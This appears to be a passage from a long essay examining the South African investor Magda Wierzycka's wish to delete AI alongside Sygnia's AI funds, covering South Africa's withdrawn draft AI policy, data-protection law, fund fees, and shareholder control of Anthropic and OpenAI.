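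The industry would also resist. In July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter defending open-weight models. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined them over the following weekend, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Anthropic was then the only major American developer that had not signed.

Enforcement would get harder every year. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer calculations, so a fixed limit would gradually allow more capable systems. Lowering the limit would restrict more harmless research.

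These arguments are good against deleting AI and fairly good against an American pause without China, but much weaker against rules for particular products. California doesn't need China's consent to stop a company from selling a flattering AI companion to a 12-year-old, and no country will lose a technological race by banning such sales.

### South Africa's draft policy

South Africa had a chance to move towards regulating AI in April 2026, but the government lost it by using AI carelessly. Cabinet approved a draft national AI policy for public comment just after the "zero value" story broke, and the communications department published it on 10 April. The department called the draft "a work-in-progress" and a point of departure, as quoted in UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

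The draft proposed strict controls on high-risk uses and lighter ones elsewhere, with the authorities in each sector deciding what counted as high-risk. It called for humans to stay in charge of important decisions and for people to be able to challenge AI decisions. It planned a regulator, an ethics board, an ombudsperson and an "AI insurance superfund", which would compensate people for harm when nobody could work out who was to blame. It also promised retraining for workers who lost their jobs. But it aimed to increase the use of AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), so it would not have given Wierzycka the regulation "against" AI that she had asked for.

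Most of the published objections came from people who wanted more AI. In an open letter on TechCentral, the investor Stafford Masie complained that the draft would create seven new bodies before the state had committed any money to computing power. He wanted a single office instead, and subsidies for running open-weight models on South African computers, where they could be adapted to local languages and clinics. He thinks these are the models a country with little money needs most, and they are also the ones Wierzycka would find hardest to delete. Masie fears job losses at least as much as she does, and calls mass displacement in such an unequal country a "social detonation", but his answer is to build an AI industry at home.

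Fourie counted eight new bodies and pointed out that the proposed superfund copied the Road Accident Fund, which has R400 billion in unfunded liabilities. He would focus on cheap internet access and use the existing Competition Commission to tackle market concentration. He supports this with a survey in which 95% of managers used AI in their working week, but the 358 respondents were registered users of an economic research bureau's website and not typical South Africans.

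Others thought the draft too vague. DLA Piper asked who would pay into the superfund and what would count as a "sufficient" explanation of an AI decision. A commentary published by Polity (2026) noted that the draft promised to minimise data collection while calling for large national datasets, and didn't explain how to do both.

Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, withdrew the draft on 26 April, 16 days after publication, because of its citations rather than these objections. The news site News24 had found that several academic journals in the reference list did not exist. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that officials had included AI-generated citations without checking them, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The department suspended two officials, and the formal withdrawal followed on 12 June, as ITWeb reported in *SA's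 draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

The department first planned to send a new version to Cabinet by November 2026. In July it changed its approach and decided that the government would issue guidelines and let each sector write its own AI strategy, according to van Rooyen's *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* (2026). By late October the target had slipped to March 2027, with public comment to follow, according to van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026). When members of a parliamentary committee asked about the rewrite in November, officials said they had no mandate to brief them. The committee was also considering a proposal for a separate AI Act, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026).

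### The law that applies meanwhile

South Africa has no law specifically about AI, but companies that use it must still obey general laws. The most important is the Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA). Section 71 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that have serious consequences for them and are based solely on automated profiling. A bank that lets software refuse a loan without any human involvement could break this rule. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, South African employment law doesn't expressly forbid fully automated decisions about staff, but they are unlawful if they breach section 71.

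Another law firm, Michalsons, says that the Consumer Protection Act can apply when AI makes decisions about customers and that the Cybercrimes Act covers some criminal uses. Olorunju (2026) argues in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation* that the country has plenty of laws but they don't fit together, and that several authorities claim jurisdiction over the same issues while gaps remain.

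One of those gaps concerns children's use of chatbots, the subject Wierzycka cares about most. POPIA generally requires a parent or guardian's consent before a company processes a child's personal information, which could in principle cover everything a child confides to a chatbot. But it doesn't limit how much the chatbot can flatter the child. South African law doesn't even require the reminder, every three hours, that the chatbot is a machine.

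## Can someone who would delete AI consistently invest in it?

Wierzycka can consistently wish that AI did not exist and still invest in it now that it does. She is probably right that AI will advance with or without Sygnia's money. Her other defence, that responsible investors can rein in AI companies, is weaker, because ordinary shareholders have almost no power over Anthropic or OpenAI, in which her AI fund holds stakes. Her view of AI is harder to reconcile with the way Sygnia advertises AI to clients.

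### Three funds that press reports confuse

| Fund | Start | What it buys | Size | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANG.AI exchange-traded fund | 2023 | Large listed technology companies | R575 million | Open |
| Attentia | 1 April 2026 | AI and space companies, listed and unlisted | R300 million | Launched, with a stock market listing planned |
| Start-up fund | Announced February 2026 | South African AI start-ups | Undisclosed | No sign that it has opened |

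According to Adejumobi, in *South Africa’s richest woman Magda Wierzycka launches AI startup fund*, FANG.AI was Sygnia's first AI-linked exchange-traded fund (a fund whose units people can buy and sell on a stock exchange). *Rise with the future*, a Sygnia page promoting its technology funds, says FANG.AI invests in businesses that use advanced technologies "to acquire and retain users". This is awkward for Wierzycka, since much of her complaint about chatbots is that they are so good at keeping children using them.

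Sygnia sells FANG.AI as part of an "AI Fund range" of six funds, which together hold about R7 billion, or 1.5% of the money it manages. The label overstates the range's focus on AI, because more than half of that money is in two funds that Sygnia benchmarks against broad indexes of 500 large American companies.

Even Sygnia's ordinary index trackers own AI companies. Webster (2026), in *Sygnia shares rise as Wierzycka doubles down on AI boom*, reports that the big technology companies now make up nearly a third of the main American share index. He also quotes Wierzycka's June letter to shareholders, where she wrote that AI as an investment theme had "dwarfed" worries about political disruption. Anyone who sells index trackers will end up holding AI companies, so the trackers reveal little about her opinions, and less than Attentia does, because she chose to create it.

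### What Attentia buys and what it charges

Sygnia launched its Attentia fund less than three weeks after the "zero value" story broke. Wierzycka named it after "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper behind today's language models, and Sygnia lists her in the fund's fact sheet as one of three portfolio managers. The fund aims to give investors a share in leading AI and space companies, including some that are still private. It may also invest in companies working on data, financial technology and quantum computing. The fact sheet doesn't name any of the companies, but McLeod reported in December that Attentia holds stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI.

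Investors pay 1.5% a year, plus a performance fee of 20% if the fund beats the STeFI index, which tracks the return on South African cash investments. Suppose the fund gains 30% in a year when cash earns 7%. If Sygnia charges the 20% only on the difference, as its description suggests, it takes 4.6% of the fund, or R13.8 million, on top of R4.5 million in ordinary fees. Because cash is an easy benchmark for a fund like this to beat, Sygnia could earn a performance fee in a year when Attentia did worse than most other AI investments.

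Sygnia is open about the fund's high risks. Investors could lose everything and may struggle to withdraw their money in the first 12 to 18 months. The fund also falls outside Regulation 28, the South African rule that limits the risks retirement savers can take. In October, Sygnia was still planning to list Attentia on the Johannesburg Stock Exchange, which would make it easier for investors to sell their investment.

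### Has the start-up fund opened?

When Wierzycka announced the start-up fund in February, she wanted it running within six months, by late August. iAfrica reported that Sygnia would invest some of its own capital, help the founders get licences and market their products, and hold a national competition to find the best ideas.

Webster wrote on 9 June that Sygnia had already launched the fund. A day later, Adegboyega reported that Wierzycka was still preparing it and had not disclosed its size or investment targets. Adegboyega's report is more specific and fits her timetable better. No announcement of an opening, a competition winner or a first investment has turned up since. The fund may have started quietly, as Attentia did, but for now there is no good reason to count it among Sygnia's investments in AI.

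### AI inside Sygnia

Sygnia also uses AI, including Claude, which makes it a customer of Anthropic as well as an investor. Wierzycka told van Niekerk in June that people still made the decisions in multi-asset funds but now did their research with the most expensive subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude. By December she was rethinking the whole company with Claude, according to McLeod, and TechCentral quoted her in a headline as saying, "All I need is a subscription to Claude".

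She has promised her staff that "not a single person is going to lose their job". She expects technology to take over more of the work while employees become "hands-on ambassadors" for clients. Sygnia employs just over 300 people, so she can probably keep this promise if the company continues to grow. Nothing published suggests that she has broken it. Operating expenses rose 21.6% in the half-year to March, and Webster reports that the company attributed this to spending on staff and technology.

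But the promise doesn't cover the harm she warns about. Sygnia could hire fewer young people without dismissing anyone, as American firms seem to have done in the occupations most exposed to AI. A commitment to keep recruiting a set number of graduates each year would address her warning about entry-level jobs much better, but she has not reported making one.

### AI is coming anyway

Wierzycka's first defence is that nobody can reverse AI, so South Africans should build and own some of it instead of buying everything from abroad. This is consistent with wanting to delete it. Someone may wish that a motorway had never come through their town and still open a petrol station beside it. Wierzycka would prefer a world without AI, but since she can't have one, her choice is whether South Africans own part of the AI that exists.

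Fear of AI can even be a reason to invest in it. If AI companies grow rich by replacing workers, a worker who owns shares in them gets back some of what she loses in wages. Economists call this hedging. But Attentia is meant for sophisticated investors who can lock up their money for years, while a school-leaver who can't find a first job usually has no savings to invest. The whole fund amounts to less than R5 for every South African, so it can protect its own investors but is too small to do much for the country.

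The defence also assumes that her money doesn't make AI's harms much worse, which is very likely true of Attentia. The entire fund is R300 million, or about $19 million at R16 to the dollar. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November stock market listing and a simultaneous private share sale, more than 6,000 times as much.

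Some of Attentia's money may never have reached an AI company. A company that issues new shares receives the cash and can spend it on data centres, but when an investor buys existing shares, the cash goes to the previous owner. Zinner makes this point about the first days of trading in Anthropic, when the share price rose from $83 to $88.91 without changing how much the company had raised. Sygnia has not said which kind of purchase it made.

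Still, 6,000 investors of Attentia's size who all reasoned like this would supply the full $117 billion. Wierzycka told van Niekerk that AI companies are "capital-hungry" and must keep spending on data centres, so the pace of future development depends partly on how much investors are willing to pay for it. "It is coming anyway" would therefore be a poor excuse for investors as a group, although it fairly describes what one small fund faces.

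The start-up fund needs a different argument, because Wierzycka wants its money to make a difference by keeping founders from leaving for London or San Francisco. But money that makes a difference to an AI start-up may also produce more AI. She can reasonably answer that these founders would build the same products abroad, so her fund would change only where the companies are based and who owns them. This is probably true of the strongest founders, who can raise money elsewhere, but it isn't true of those who would otherwise have given up and taken a job at a bank.

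Whether extra start-ups would be bad depends on what they make. A program that helps nurses read X-rays does none of the harm she describes, while a chatbot that acts as a teenager's best friend does a lot of it. She could refuse to fund companion chatbots for children, but none of the reports on the fund mentions such a rule.

### How shareholders can influence a company

In a second, more ambitious defence, Wierzycka told van Niekerk that investing in AI was "a little bit like ESG", the practice of considering environmental, social and governance issues when choosing investments. She said that if responsible investors who can rein in AI stay away, the result is "a completely unregulated Wild West". She didn't explain how they would rein it in.

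Shareholders normally influence a company by voting. In most companies each share carries one vote, and shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders can also put their own proposals to a vote, although in the United States the board can usually ignore the result.

Small investors have sometimes achieved a lot this way. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02% of the oil company ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to elect three directors who knew more about clean energy. Its stake was worth about $40 million, about twice as much as Attentia. People still argue about how much this changed ExxonMobil, but the election shows that Wierzycka's idea isn't absurd.

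It worked because ExxonMobil's large shareholders had enough votes to defeat management. Many technology companies prevent this with dual-class shares, which give some owners far more votes per share than others. Suppose a company's founders own 20 shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 80 with one vote each. The founders own only a fifth of the company, but they have 200 of the 280 votes, or 71%, and can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

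Founders use supervoting shares to protect themselves from shareholder pressure, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, which gives Meta and Snap as examples. These shares are increasingly common. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share.

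Shareholder proposals about AI have struggled even at companies without dual-class shares. In 2024 the American trade union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they used AI and what ethical rules they followed. Both proposals lost, with about 37% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, though these are good results for a shareholder proposal. A proposal to withdraw a profitable product would very likely do worse than these requests for a report. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls around 60% of the votes, no proposal can pass unless he agrees.

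### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 while about a hundred people protested outside its San Francisco offices (AFP, *'We don’t want to die': protesters slam Claude creator Anthropic after IPO*, 2026). The public could now buy shares in the company but could not buy control of it.

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
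| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of the board |
| A | The public, and the founders too | The remaining 49.9%, at one vote per share |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

A fifth class, for employees, can vote only on certain limited matters. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. One exception is that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share of the votes, it is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The other is that the founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. Neither gives an investor a practical way to restrain the company today.

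The trust exists to look after the public interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as independent and without a financial interest in the company. Former central banker Ben Bernanke is one of them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

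This arrangement may or may not restrain Anthropic when safety becomes expensive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asks who could say no at that point, and the trust has not yet publicly faced such a test. But the arrangement does weaken Wierzycka's argument. She fears that irresponsible investors will take over if responsible ones stay away. Public shareholders can't take over Anthropic, whatever their morals, so she doesn't need to buy shares to keep worse people out.

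### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI had not listed its shares by July 2026, when *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that it might do so in 2027. A nonprofit foundation controls the business. Under the *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (California Attorney General, 2025), only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors, as long as the foundation keeps its special class of shares. Even Microsoft, which received a 27% stake in the restructuring (Fortune, 2025), did not get control.

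On questions of safety and security, the directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. A safety committee at the foundation can also stop a model's release. However, Transformer adds that the two boards had almost the same members, who largely deferred to Altman, so the foundation may be supervising itself.

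Investors without votes have influenced OpenAI, but the result doesn't help Wierzycka's case. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Stokel-Walker recalls that Altman was back four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors. By then, most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Whether or not the board was right, the investors used their influence to overrule the people whose job was to restrain the company.

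Those investors had influence because of their money, and money works in a similar way at Anthropic. Google's shares there carry no votes, but Zinner reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock in November and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more, subject to conditions. A company has to listen to a partner that large in a way it doesn't have to listen to a fund with $19 million.

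### Selling or voting?

Investors can also put pressure on a company by selling its shares or refusing to buy them. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares selling with voting, and its conclusion is the best academic support for Wierzycka's second defence.

Suppose a change would cost a company $100 million and prevent $300 million of harm to other people. An investor who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100. If she cares about other people even a little, she will probably think this is worth it and vote for the change. If most shareholders do the same, the company makes the change. But if she sells her shares in protest, somebody who cares less buys them at a slightly lower price, and the company carries on much as before. Selling works only if so many investors refuse to own the company that it can no longer raise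 money cheaply.

Broccardo and colleagues found that voting generally does more good than selling, provided that investors spread their money over many companies and most investors care at least slightly about the harm. Under those conditions, responsible investors should keep their shares, as Wierzycka says.

Their argument, however, assumes that shareholders' votes can affect a company's decisions. At Anthropic the founders can outvote everyone else, and at OpenAI the foundation appoints the board, so the result doesn't apply to either company. It may well apply to Microsoft or Amazon, where each share has one vote. Selling wouldn't give an investor much influence either. If Attentia sold its Anthropic shares, another investor would quickly buy them.

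Hart signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared around the time of the listing and accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors". Its signatories, who also include Tegmark and Marcus, don't ask investors to sell. Anthropic has long argued that its safety mission requires control to stay with the founders and the trust.

### Do Attentia's holdings carry a vote?

Sygnia has not published which class of shares Attentia holds, or whether it holds them directly, so nobody outside Sygnia can be certain whether Attentia has a vote. Investors often buy into private companies through an intermediary that owns the shares and casts any votes. If Attentia did this, it would have a claim on the profits but no say in the company's decisions.

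Its clients own life insurance policies whose value follows the fund, so they can't attend a shareholders' meeting or tell anyone how to vote. Any vote would belong to Sygnia or an intermediary.

The most favorable assumption for Wierzycka is that Attentia directly owns Class A shares in Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, worth about $1.4 trillion at the offer price. Even if Attentia had put its entire $19 million into Class A shares, it would own about one share in every 75,000, and the founders could still outvote it.

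Wierzycka has better opportunities for influence elsewhere. Sygnia's index funds hold shares in large American companies where votes do count, and it could publish how it votes on AI proposals and work with bigger investors. No account of Sygnia doing either has turned up. She would have even more influence over start-ups. In February she complained that American venture capital firms "put $500,000 into the company, and suddenly they have the company". A fund with that much control could require a start-up to make sure its chatbot doesn't flatter children. Her second defence therefore suits the start-up fund, which doesn't seem to have opened, much better than the fund that has.

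Attentia also gives her a financial reason not to rein in AI. Its performance fee grows with the value of its holdings, and a strict law against AI, like the one she called for in the podcast, could destroy much of that value. This makes her unlikely to slow AI companies down, although she may still speak out about regulation, and she kept attacking AI in public after the fund's launch.

### Financial value and social value

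Several journalists have noticed the tension. When Van Niekerk raised it with Wierzycka, she replied, "I'm always a world of contradictions." Billionaires.Africa (2026) described a commercial decision that "runs parallel to her fears". A critic could go further and argue that the investments refute her claim, since nobody invests in something that adds zero value.

That argument confuses two kinds of value. A company has financial value if investors expect it to make profits. Its social value is its net benefit to everyone it affects. A tobacco company can be worth billions while its products kill many of its customers. By buying shares in Anthropic, Wierzycka shows only that she expects the company to make money.

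She has been right about that so far. Anthropic's offer price in November implied a value of about $1.4 trillion, up from the $950 billion she quoted in June, although part of the increase was new money that investors had just put in. Her pessimism about society is consistent with her optimism about the shares, because both come from her prediction that AI will concentrate wealth in a few companies. Someone who expects that should also expect those companies to be good investments.

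A critic could still object that it is wrong to profit from something you believe harms children, even if your money changes nothing. A pacifist who buys shares in a weapons manufacturer because war is coming anyway has consistent beliefs, but many people would think less of him. Wierzycka has not answered this objection. She could say that she manages other people's savings and owes them a good return, which is a fair defence of holding AI companies in an index fund. It is a weaker defence of Attentia, because no client forced her to create it.

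Sygnia's marketing is a bigger problem for Wierzycka than the investments. In the fact sheet that lists her as a portfolio manager, Sygnia says Attentia's companies are working on technologies with "the potential to exponentially change the world for the better". It recommends the fund to people who want high returns "while positively affecting humanity". These are claims about social value, and the fund started about two months before she told van Niekerk she would delete AI if she could.

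Wierzycka thinks the world would be better off without AI, but a client reading the fact sheet would conclude that she, as one of the fund's managers, thinks the opposite. The word "potential" makes the fact sheet's claim less definite, and someone in the marketing department may have written the text. Wierzycka also accepts that AI will bring medical breakthroughs. Sygnia could remove the contradiction without selling any shares by promising clients only a chance of high returns and removing the reference to humanity.
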